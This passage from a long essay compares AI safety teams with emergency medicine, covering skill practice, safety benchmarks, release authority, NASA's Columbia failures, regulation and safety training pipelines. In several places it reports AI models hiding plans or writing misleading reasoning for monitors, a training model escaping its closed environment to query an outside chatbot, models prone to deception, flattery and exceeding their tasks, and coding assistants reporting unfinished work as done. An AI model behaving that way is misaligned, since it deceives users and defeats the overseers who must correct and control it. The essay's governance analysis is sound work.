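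Intubation, or putting a breathing tube into the windpipe, allows a partial test. Anaesthetists do it routinely for operations, emergency doctors do it for some of their sickest patients, and researchers can count how often the first attempt succeeds. The Irish *National Emergency Resuscitation Airway Audit (NERAA)* covered 118 patients in emergency departments. Doctors from anaesthesia and intensive care succeeded at the first attempt in 51 of 54 patients (94 per cent), and emergency doctors in 55 of 64 (86 per cent). Chance could explain the difference, but the audit was too small to rule out a real one.

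In the audit, emergency doctors did 65 per cent of the intubations in departments with more than 50,000 visits a year, but only 16 per cent in smaller ones. An emergency specialist in a small Irish hospital may seldom intubate anyone. Anaesthetists in large hospitals have given up many emergency cases, but they can still practise in the operating theatre. Ward doctors who stop seeing emergencies have no comparable place to practise handling them.

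*The success of pre-hospital tracheal intubation by different pre-hospital providers* groups earlier studies by the skill of the people who inserted the tube. Experienced consultant anaesthetists had a median success rate of 99.4 per cent. Doctors training in emergency medicine or anaesthesia, with some anaesthetic experience, reached 98.6 per cent. People with little such experience, most of them not doctors, reached 91.7 per cent. That means about 6, 14 and 83 failures per thousand patients. The consultants failed less than half as often as the middle group, which gives some support to the anaesthetists' claim to greater depth. But some time in anaesthesia was enough to remove most of the failures. The groups come from different studies with different patients, so the small difference between the top two groups is less reliable than the large difference between the second and third.

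Experience made a much bigger difference than specialty did in Ireland. *Association of Number of Physician Postgraduate Years With Patient Intubation Outcomes* covers 11,297 patients in emergency departments. After adjustment for other differences, the success rate for first attempts at intubation was 23 percentage points lower among doctors in their first year after qualifying than among those in their sixth year or later. Doctors in their first two years nevertheless treated 40 per cent of the patients. A smaller study of cardiac arrests, *Success of airway management in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest using different devices*, found no significant difference in success rates between emergency doctors (63.4 per cent) and ambulance staff (59.1 per cent).

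Practice therefore seems to protect skill at intubation better than any particular certificate. An emergency specialist who regularly spends time in an operating theatre should stay close to an anaesthetist's standard, but may not without that practice. Intubation is only one technique, however, and success rates don't show whether the doctor was right to intubate. These studies also don't test Fritsche's prediction, because none of them followed the doctors who stopped treating emergencies.

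### Safety researchers and model training

AI safety researchers depend on machine learning much as emergency doctors depend on anaesthesia, but machine learning changes faster. Until about 2024, post-training relied heavily on people comparing a model's answers. Developers have since added much more training on tasks that a program or another model can grade, such as coding problems. A safety researcher who stopped following the field before that change would understand how a model learns to please human judges but might know little about how it learns to cheat an automatic test.

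Some safety research is impossible without access to training. Bowen Baker and his colleagues found that penalising a model for suspicious plans taught it to hide them. To show this, they had to train the model with the penalty and compare the results, which required the company's training software, its graders and enough chips. They could not have learned this by questioning a finished model. Contact with the training team doesn't guarantee enough chips, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found.

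Other safety work needs less contact. Someone who tests whether a model could help make a biological weapon needs full access to the model and must know biology well, but doesn't need to know how last week's training run went. Researchers who study what happens inside a network can do much of their work on saved copies. A developer can therefore place some safety staff beside the people who train models and others elsewhere. The intubation studies suggest that regular practice may be enough for many of them. A company could arrange that practice through rotations.

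### Do other engineers stop checking?

The first step of Fritsche's argument applies poorly to AI. Any number of engineers can read the same test results or try the same evaluation on copies of a model, so a safety team that practises these skills doesn't take the opportunity away from anyone else. Chips and experienced supervisors are scarce, but there is no equivalent of the limited room at a patient's bedside. Engineers are more likely to lose these skills because they think they no longer need them than because they can't get practice.

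Suppose the engineers who build a set of training tasks catch 50 of every 100 faults in it, and the company then adds a safety team that catches 80 per cent of the faults it receives. If everyone keeps checking, the number that get through falls from 50 to 10:

100 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.8) = 10

If the engineers stop checking, 20 faults get through. That is still fewer than before the company had the team, but twice as many as if the engineers had kept checking. If the team could catch only 40 per cent, 60 would get through, more than if the company had never had the team. A catch rate that low is most likely for faults in details that only the engineers know well, such as a grader that gives full marks to an empty file. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two groups tend to miss different faults. If they miss the same ones, the engineers' checks add less and the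 company loses less when they stop.

The best available evidence is indirect. In the sepsis experiment with teams of AI agents, naming a safety lead improved the programs, so the lead more than made up for any loss of care among the other coders. But people, unlike those agents, work together for years, so they have time to get used to relying on someone else.

### A safety method that became product training

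Skills can also spread from safety researchers to everyone else. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, described it as a way to teach a system a goal that is hard to write down. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices.

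With a chatbot, people compare two answers, A and B. A second network, the reward model, gives each answer a score, r, and engineers adjust it until the scores predict the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and 73 per cent if A scores one point higher. Engineers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

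Each answer gets a single score, so the formula doesn't separate a preference for safer answers from a preference for cleverer or more flattering ones. The same training can make a model safer and more appealing to customers. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released that November.

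Product engineers now practise a technique safety researchers helped to invent, which is the opposite of the loss Fritsche feared. But they use it mainly to make models that people like, and OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, showed how that aim can conflict with safety. Knowing the technique doesn't give an engineer a reason to look for such conflicts.

### Where safety and general ability overlap

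Developers measure models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measured anything that ordinary progress would not improve anyway. They combined a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated the models' rankings on that score with their rankings on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed.

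| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Correct answers about long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| Answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Confidence that matches how often the model is right | 0.20 |
| Resistance to one kind of automated attack on its safeguards | −0.43 |
| Ignorance of facts useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

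Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so the measures in the top two rows were at least as strongly correlated with general ability as those tests were with one another. A developer would have improved both measures just by building a larger model. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting that kind of improvement as progress in safety. The measure in the bottom row gets worse as models become more capable. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which could be judged less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 could not help design a weapon.

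For a developer deciding how to divide the work, the table suggests that product teams will deal with some safety problems in their ordinary work, while other problems need someone who works on them deliberately. The table is only a rough guide, because the companies with the most capable models may also have done the most safety training, which would produce a correlation even if the two kinds of work had nothing in common.

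Later research supports the overlap but shows that it is harder to measure. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 of the benchmarks in their main analysis. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to general ability than to scores on other benchmarks with the same label. In one bias benchmark, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may answer "John" either because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Companies often report this benchmark as their only measure of bias.

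Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and general ability did not explain the pattern. A team that works only on refusals could therefore make the product worse without noticing, unless it sees the complaints that product staff receive.

The way a benchmark calculates its score matters too. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides which were unsafe. The official score correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, while the share of harmless records that the model correctly called harmless correlated at only 0.16. A program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models on the official score. Wang and colleagues also thought at first that models which did well on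 one safety benchmark did badly on another, because the correlation was −0.64 among seven models, but it was 0.02 among 18 models.

Catching errors like these takes skill in statistics and testing, which safety staff share with the people who measure ordinary performance. If the two groups never talk, each has to discover the same mistakes separately.

### Who works with whom

Researchers can share a subject and still work mostly apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It compared safety (mainly the control of advanced systems) with ethics (mainly fairness, accountability and harm to people today). Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field.

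The separation is real but less extreme than that figure suggests, because half of those authors had keywords from both fields in their papers. Roytburg and Miller also stress how much the connection depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of this dependence comes from how researchers collaborate in general.

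The study includes only papers about safety or ethics, so it can't show how often safety researchers work with the people who make models more capable. It also leaves out preprints and company reports. A developer could learn more about its own staff by checking who reviews whose code and attends whose meetings. The result is still a warning that two groups can both work on making AI less harmful and rarely write papers together.

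### The criticism from safety engineering

AI safety researchers have also had little contact with the engineers who make aircraft and nuclear plants safe. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues that public attention to human extinction has pushed those engineers aside. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), her review with Balint Gyevnar, covered 383 papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few explicitly discussed extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested a practical remedy. Research was therefore closer to engineering than the public debate implied. But the prominent words in the review include "robust", "agent" and "explore", which come largely from machine learning.

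In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) use the design of an autopilot to illustrate what they think is missing. Engineers start by describing the aircraft, the weather and the crew. They write down what the autopilot should do, look for ways this could cause harm, and set requirements to prevent it. They check that the requirements cover all the dangers they found, specify how the system will work, and verify that the finished system meets the requirements. Finally, they put the evidence into an "assurance case", a structured argument that the aircraft is safe enough to fly.

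Bloomfield and Rushby say that modern aircraft accidents have come from mistakes in the requirements, and none from a failure to check the finished system against them. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt properly with the danger of a single faulty sensor. The AI safety frameworks they examined relied on weaker methods, such as asking testers to provoke bad behaviour and then adjusting the model. They compare this to "the fox guarding the henhouse", because the model, which nobody fully trusts, also has to provide the protection. A safety engineer would add a simpler system outside the model, such as a program that prevents a coding assistant from deleting files, regardless of the model's output.

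Bloomfield and Rushby also accept the main reply from AI researchers, which is that verification depends on knowing how a system works, and nobody knows this in enough detail for a large neural network. The earlier steps are hard too, because a general-purpose model may be used in a hospital, a bank or a school, and its developer can't list the dangers of each. Bloomfield and Rushby think the companies that build those applications must do this part, which leaves the developer to decide what it can usefully promise those companies about the model.

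Learned systems can also undermine an external guard. Unlike a reactor, a model can learn to hide its plans from a monitor, as Baker's did. A guard that reads a model's reasoning is therefore less dependable than one that limits what the model can do. OpenAI's 2026 monitoring system, which sets a 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm, is closer to traditional practice than the frameworks Bloomfield and Rushby criticised, but it still depends on the monitor detecting the danger.

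Spreading safety work among machine-learning engineers would not supply the missing knowledge, because most of them have never done a hazard analysis. A dedicated team could hire people who have, but those hires would still need colleagues who know how the model learned its behaviour. A safety engineer from aviation is unlikely to guess that a grader rewarded the model for cheating.

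## Authority: who can stop a release

A safety researcher may know exactly how a model learned to cheat and still be unable to stop its release. Emergency doctors seldom face this problem, because their colleagues rarely caused the patient's illness. AI safety staff examine models their colleagues built, and a bad result can delay the income that funds both groups' salaries. An arrangement that works in an emergency department could therefore fail at an AI developer, even if the staff are equally skilled.

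### How the conflict of interest works

Hospitals have conflicts of interest too, since an emergency doctor sometimes treats a patient harmed by a colleague's operation or prescription. But most emergencies start outside the hospital, while every AI release decision is about the company's own product.

The conflict can distort the evidence even when everyone is honest. Suppose a model that ought to fail a safety test has a 20 per cent chance of passing by luck. The people who want to release it check for bugs in the test after each failure, find something plausible, and run it again. If they allow themselves three attempts, the chance that the bad model passes at least once is:

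1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

Each rerun may have had a sensible reason. The bias comes from looking for bugs only after a failure. A tester with no stake in the release would be more likely to check passing runs as well.

Even a company that judged risk perfectly could profit from a release that is bad for society as a whole. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that does $100 billion of damage, and a month's delay would remove the risk but cost the company $500 million. The expected damage is $1 billion, so waiting is worthwhile for society. But if an accident would cost the company only $5 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected loss is $50 million, and it does better by releasing at once. An independent safety team can give the chief executive an honest estimate of the risk, but it cannot make the company pay for harm to other people, which takes law or owners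 willing to accept lower profits.

Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that competition pushes developers to neglect safety, while mostly the developers themselves or testers they hire check their claims. They propose that developers document their safety practices throughout development and disclose them to an independent auditor, with clear rules on who is liable for harm.

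### Three separate powers

A company's safety staff need the power to see a model early, report problems to someone other than its developers, and block or delay its release. The company can grant any of these powers without the others.

| Power | Dedicated team | Distributed work | Mixed arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the model early | Only if the training team gives access | Yes, because the same people build it | Yes, through safety staff in the training teams |
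| Report past its developers | Yes, unless the team's manager also runs research | Only by going over their own manager's head | Yes, if the central unit decides those staff members' pay and promotion |
| Block or delay release | Only if the rules require the team's approval | Usually belongs to a manager who wants the release | Possible if the teams supply evidence and the central unit must approve it |

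Distributed safety work does best on early access and worst on the other two. An engineer who notices a fault in a grader knows about it months before an outside tester could, but may have to report it to the person who set the deadline. A dedicated team has its own manager, though that helps less if the manager's boss also runs research, as has been the case at OpenAI since July 2026.

Companies can also give some of these powers to all employees. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets any employee ask for a summary of a model's test results and the recommendation that followed, with limits for very sensitive information. Employees can also report suspected breaches of the framework through a separate channel. An engineer can therefore act without the support of a reluctant manager, though doing so still takes some courage.

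The power to block a release depends heavily on what happens when nobody is sure the model is safe. If a release goes ahead unless someone objects, the safety staff have to prove the danger before the deadline. When it needs their approval, the developers have to show that the model is safe, and missing evidence delays the launch. OpenAI has moved towards this stricter rule for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reward-based training of their most advanced models. It still describes a full safety case, of the kind that aviation uses, as a goal.

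### The safety organisation at NASA

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch, 16 days earlier. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests.

NASA had safety staff at its headquarters and at its space centres. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that these staff were not independent of the shuttle programme. The programme paid for the safety work that was supposed to check it. The headquarters safety office wrote policy but had no direct authority over the programme's safety staff, who could not do their own detailed analyses. In meetings, the programme's engineers nearly always had more information than the safety staff did.

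During Columbia's flight, the safety staff who attended the managers' meetings were mostly passive. The board also found that engineers worried about the foam had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, when normally the programme would have had to prove that it was safe.

In 1986, after the loss of the shuttle Challenger, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office. NASA created one but did not give it the direct authority the commission wanted. The Columbia board therefore recommended that headquarters fund a technical authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule, and that the safety office get its own resources and direct control of the shuttle's safety staff.

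One accident can't prove that an independent team would have saved the crew. Foam had struck shuttles many times without disaster, and independent analysts might have misjudged the danger too. But NASA's safety staff had the titles and managers of a dedicated unit, but not the means to challenge the programme. An AI safety team that has to ask the research department for chips is in much the same position, because it needs those chips to check the department's results. OpenAI's Superalignment team had this problem, although it researched future systems and its job was not to approve releases.

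### The three-lines model

Many banks and other large companies divide responsibility for risk into three "lines". Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, applied the idea to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). The first line is the research and product teams, who are responsible for the risks their work creates. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who oversee those teams, set standards and offer expert help. The third is the internal auditors, who check both groups and report to the board of directors, so that the board doesn't depend entirely on the chief executive's account.

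For the coding assistant that reports unfinished work as done, the post-training engineers would have to fix the grader and test the result. The oversight unit would decide how many false reports are acceptable and check the engineers' evidence. Months later, an auditor might pick ten releases and look for any that went ahead despite a failed test. The engineers keep their duty after the company sets up a safety unit. This partly addresses the fear Thomas Werner raised in Berlin that managers would treat a new specialty as permission to withdraw everyone else.

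AI safety teams don't fit neatly into this scheme. Researchers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests are doing the developers' work, and if they also judge whether the training succeeded, they are checking their own work. A company could have a large safety department and still have nobody in the overseeing role. Having one group do the safety training and another decide whether it is adequate may be enough to fix this.

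Schuett acknowledges that there is little evidence that the model works. Many banks used a version of it before the 2008 financial crisis. With three groups checking, each may assume that another will catch the problem. Kierans and colleagues offer Japan's nuclear industry as a warning, since it had formal procedures for managing risk before the Fukushima disaster. They cite research that attributes the disaster partly to the industry's habit of overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge".

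Outsiders can do some of the auditing. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the arrangements include a secure on-site workplace, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes. The assessors don't depend on OpenAI for promotion, though they still need its permission to return.

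### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it had scored poorly on alignment tests. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson 2026) reports that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* calls the decision a delay and attributes it to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers.

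Jain explained the decision but may not have had the power to make it. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or a designate makes the final decision on a release. The Safety Advisory Group can make recommendations but cannot block a release. Its members serve one-year terms, and the chief executive or designate appoints both them and the chair. The same person decides what resources the framework gets and can act without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". The board's safety committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it.

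Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, so these rules may have changed since.

Much about the decision is not public, including the model's scores, the pass mark and the advisory group's recommendation. The 2025 framework does not supply the missing pass mark. Its thresholds cover what a model can do in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It mentions deception only in listing "sufficiently minimal indications" of such behaviour as one possible argument that a model is safe. Without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI holds its next model to the same standard.

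The decision is still good evidence that safety tests can stop a planned release at OpenAI, even after reorganisations that critics expected to weaken its safety work. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had released the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease. Safety staff probably have more influence when they can point to an agreed test than when they only feel uneasy, because a manager has to overrule a test result openly.

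But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so the commercial sacrifice may have been smaller than it looked. A model that customers love but safety staff think is dangerous would be a harder case.

In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) had proposed judging the company's new structure by whether OpenAI announced its next pause or somebody else discovered it. OpenAI did fairly well by that standard, since Jain discussed the decision on the record as soon as the news came out. Jackson also gives the company credit, but objects that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. The objection holds even if OpenAI decided correctly, because a competitor with the same test results could have released the model.

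### Stopping a model before anyone releases it

The model mainly responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a veto over releases would not have prevented the attack. Somebody also needs the authority to stop training, testing and internal use.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out the company's rules for stopping a release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes them in detail. A model passes through three stages: research in a closed environment, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to customers. Before each move, a safety review must assess the model and the safeguards around it. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and the board's safety committee oversees them. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop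 training or withhold the model.

The move to internal use deserves particular attention because the model can then reach the internet, staff messages and the company's source code. A company that reviews models only before public release gives them this access before anyone has reviewed them.

OpenAI has also built a central control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the computers that run the model, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function. People may take much longer to give the order. On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in its closed environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The work continued for another two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause if they could not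 rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If that rule covered this case, they missed the limit by about two hours. The company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

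An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security.

The sources were anonymous, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so Mills's account can't show what share of staff agree. But the worries about control fit what OpenAI has disclosed. Anthropic is also right about internal models, as the Hugging Face attack showed, so the common proposal to keep the strongest models inside the company looks less safe than it sounds. Neither company's reply gives employees any new power, and a promise to hold back depends on executives whom some employees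 distrust.

Any OpenAI employee can also make a problem known by proposing that the company publish an account of a safety incident. If people disagree about publishing it, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused. The Act lets the European Commission fine developers of these models from 2 August 2026.

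The code's safety chapter divides responsibility much as Schuett does:

- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages severe risks.
- Executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run research or products.
- An audit function checks the whole system and reports to the overseeing body.

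Signatories also agree to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to let employees challenge decisions without retaliation. The commitment on computing power could have helped the Superalignment team, though the code sets no percentage.

The separation of duties matters for OpenAI, which put Mia Glaese in charge of both research and safety in July 2026. Under the code, Glaese could own the risks but could not also be the independent monitor in the arrangement above. The code treats that arrangement as sufficient but does not require it, so OpenAI could either give the monitoring role to someone else or try to show that a different structure works as well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, assigns oversight in Europe to the board of its Irish subsidiary. It does not name an executive as monitor, though it is a public summary and the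 full version may do so. For release decisions, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, and so back to the chief executive.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. Companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and describe the internal governance that puts it into practice. They must also report serious incidents to the state and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, which then go to the company's directors. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million. The law does not require a separate safety team or give anyone the right to block a release.

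The law makes a company follow its own framework, so its duties depend largely on what it promised. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control. This is an accusation, not a court's finding. If the complaint succeeds, it would give other developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less.

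New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee those developers. The bill the legislature first passed also prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with Hochul removed that ban. Under the original wording, a safety team that found such a risk could have told the chief executive that releasing the model would be illegal, which is closer to a veto than anything in OpenAI's 2025 framework.

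## Training and careers: whether AI safety can support a specialty

An emergency doctor who falls out with a hospital's managers keeps a certificate that other hospitals recognise. A safety researcher who opposes a release and loses the argument has only a reputation to take elsewhere, and few companies build the most advanced models. A recognised specialty might make such a researcher more willing to object. But a specialty needs five things to last:

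- a curriculum stable enough to examine
- places where trainees can practise
- people to teach them
- posts for them afterwards
- a reason for employers to require the certificate

AI safety has jobs, and anyone with access to models and chips has plenty of opportunity to practise. But the field is short of teachers, its subject changes quickly, and employers have little reason to ask for a certificate.

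### Practice and teachers

Emergency medicine can express what its trainees need as numbers of patients. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) sets the rules for American residencies. In its *Summary and Impact of Major Requirement Revisions* (2025), a committee proposed that every programme have at least 3,000 patient visits and 120 critically ill patients for each trainee. Programme directors thought, on average, that a trainee needed to see about 4,700 patients. The committee chose a lower minimum after finding that even 4,000 would put many programmes at a disadvantage, so the standard depended partly on how many patients existing hospitals could provide.

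An AI safety trainee can look for faults by running the same model a thousand times, or create them by training a small model to misbehave, while an emergency medicine trainee has to wait for patients to arrive. This work requires computing power, which is becoming a large part of the cost of training people in the field. MATS, a nonprofit that runs the field's best-documented fellowship, offers each fellow $19,200 for living expenses and $24,000 of computing power in its winter 2027 programme, compared with $15,000 and $12,000 in summer 2026. It also provides housing and meals.

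Teachers are harder to provide. In summer 2026 MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and many of the mentors were researchers at organizations such as Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Each fellow works on a mentor's research for about three months, and some stay for another six months or more. This is close to an apprenticeship, and a mentor who takes on more fellows has less time for research.

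Training places are severely short. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, 2,210 people applied for that summer's programme and about 120 (5 per cent) received offers. Many of the others may have been unsuitable, and some people apply several times. MATS has since moved to three fellowships a year. If each took 120 people, MATS would train 360 a year, compared with the more than 3,000 trainees American emergency medicine takes on.

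### Where the trainees go

About three-quarters of the people who completed the MATS fellowship before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. The fellowship may not have caused their choice, because it selects people who already want such work. MATS warns that its 2025 alumni survey, which had 123 respondents, is heavily skewed towards successful alumni.

People can also work in AI safety without having a post. MATS followed up the fellows who had extended their stay after an early 2024 programme. Within five months, 61 per cent were working full time on AI safety, but 33 per cent were doing independent research, only 6 per cent had joined technical safety organisations, and 17 per cent had not found a job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded. Companies have hired many more safety staff since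 then, so the figures for recent fellows may be better.

A company residency leads more directly to a job. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work and second-hand source, reports that Anthropic's fellowship lasts six months and pays $2,100 a week, and that more than 40 per cent of its fellows have gone on to full-time jobs at the company. It also lists shorter courses, such as ARENA, a five-week programme in London.

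Universities train safety researchers too, through doctoral programmes and centres such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. These researchers are hard to count because a student who writes a thesis on AI safety usually graduates in computer science. A doctorate shows that its holder has done original research on one problem, while an emergency medicine examination tests whether every candidate can handle the same range of problems.

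### Is there a certificate that employers recognise?

No leading AI developer is known to require an examination or licence for its safety researchers. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers an examination in AI governance, but it is meant for people who apply laws and company policies, and passing it doesn't show that someone can find a fault in a model's training. The European and Californian laws on advanced AI require procedures and reports, but not licensed staff.

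The closest thing to a common test is the one that people take to get into a fellowship. For its technical research track in summer 2026, MATS combined scores for research skills (RS), technical execution (TE) and soft skills (SS), using language models to grade applicants' materials:

Score = 0.50 × RS + 0.35 × TE + 0.15 × SS

Before doing this, MATS multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience matched the projects on offer, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area, and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. That makes sense when mentors need help with particular projects. It would not suit a certificate, which has to mean the same thing to every employer, because the same person could score differently the following year if the projects changed.

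Hospitals need certificates partly because they can't safely test a stranger on their patients. An AI company can give applicants a programming task, read their papers and talk to a former mentor, whom its staff may well know. A bank or hospital that buys AI systems has fewer people who can judge a candidate, so such buyers may want a certificate before developers do.

American emergency medicine shows that employers might not insist on a certificate even when a good one exists. Gettel, Courtney and Venkatesh (2022) report in *Emergency Medicine Workforce Entry & Attrition* that in 2013, emergency physicians made up 71.2 per cent of the clinicians providing emergency care in American cities, but only 51.3 per cent in rural areas. The rest included other doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In *Hot Take*, an anonymous emergency doctor, emskeptic, complained of working beside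 newly qualified family doctors for the same pay. Others on the forum replied that this was unusual, and that more hospitals in their areas now demanded the certificate. Whether a hospital demands it probably depends on how many certified doctors live nearby, because a hospital with no certified applicants has to hire someone without the certificate.

### Too many doctors, then too few trainees

A specialty also has to guess years ahead how many people to train. *The Emergency Medicine Physician Workforce* (2021) forecast that in 2030 the United States would have 7,845 more emergency physicians than it needed. In the scenario it described as most likely, training grew by 2 per cent a year, 3 per cent of emergency physicians left each year, and visits rose 11 per cent above their 2018 level.

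Medical students then turned away from the specialty. They apply through the Match, a national system that assigns graduates to training places. *Five-Year Trends in Emergency Medicine Match Results and Future Outlook* (Sheng, Simon and colleagues, 2025) gives the results up to 2025, and the latest are from the organisation that runs the Match (NRMP, 2026). The table shows places before a second round, in which programmes can fill empty places.

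| Year | Places offered | Places unfilled | Share filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,840 | 14 | 99.5% |
| 2022 | 2,921 | 219 | 92.5% |
| 2023 | 3,010 | 554 | 81.6% |
| 2024 | 3,026 | 135 | 95.5% |
| 2025 | 3,068 | 65 | 97.9% |
| 2026 | 3,198 | 140 | 95.6% |

The forecast was only one cause. Sheng and colleagues also mention the pandemic, patients stuck in emergency departments waiting for beds, and the growing role of corporations in medicine. Hospitals had tripled the number of training places since 2001, so when applicants fell by a quarter between 2021 and 2023, there were fewer applicants than places.

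By 2025 there were slightly more applicants than in 2021, but the mix of schools they came from had changed. Final-year students at the American medical schools that award the MD degree filled 62.5 per cent of the matched places in 2021 and 45.9 per cent in 2025. Graduates of osteopathic schools, which award a separate American medical degree, and of foreign schools made up most of the difference. In 2026 hospitals added 130 places and 55 more people matched than the year before, so the rise in unfilled places that year doesn't mean that interest fell again.

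The forecast surplus may never occur. Gettel and colleagues point out that it would shrink to 2,486 if 4 per cent of emergency physicians left each year rather than 3. Chaudhary and Agrawal (2026), in *Post-Pandemic Evaluation of Emergency Medicine Workforce Stability*, put the actual rate at 5.3 to 5.7 per cent. Some of those doctors come back, so the rate of permanent departures, 3.8 to 4.9 per cent, is probably the better comparison. If every extra percentage point reduces the surplus by the same amount, the result would range from a surplus of about 3,600 doctors to a shortage of about 2,300. Chaudhary and Agrawal also attribute the forecast to the unusually low number of visits in 2020, but this is less convincing because the task force measured growth from 2018.

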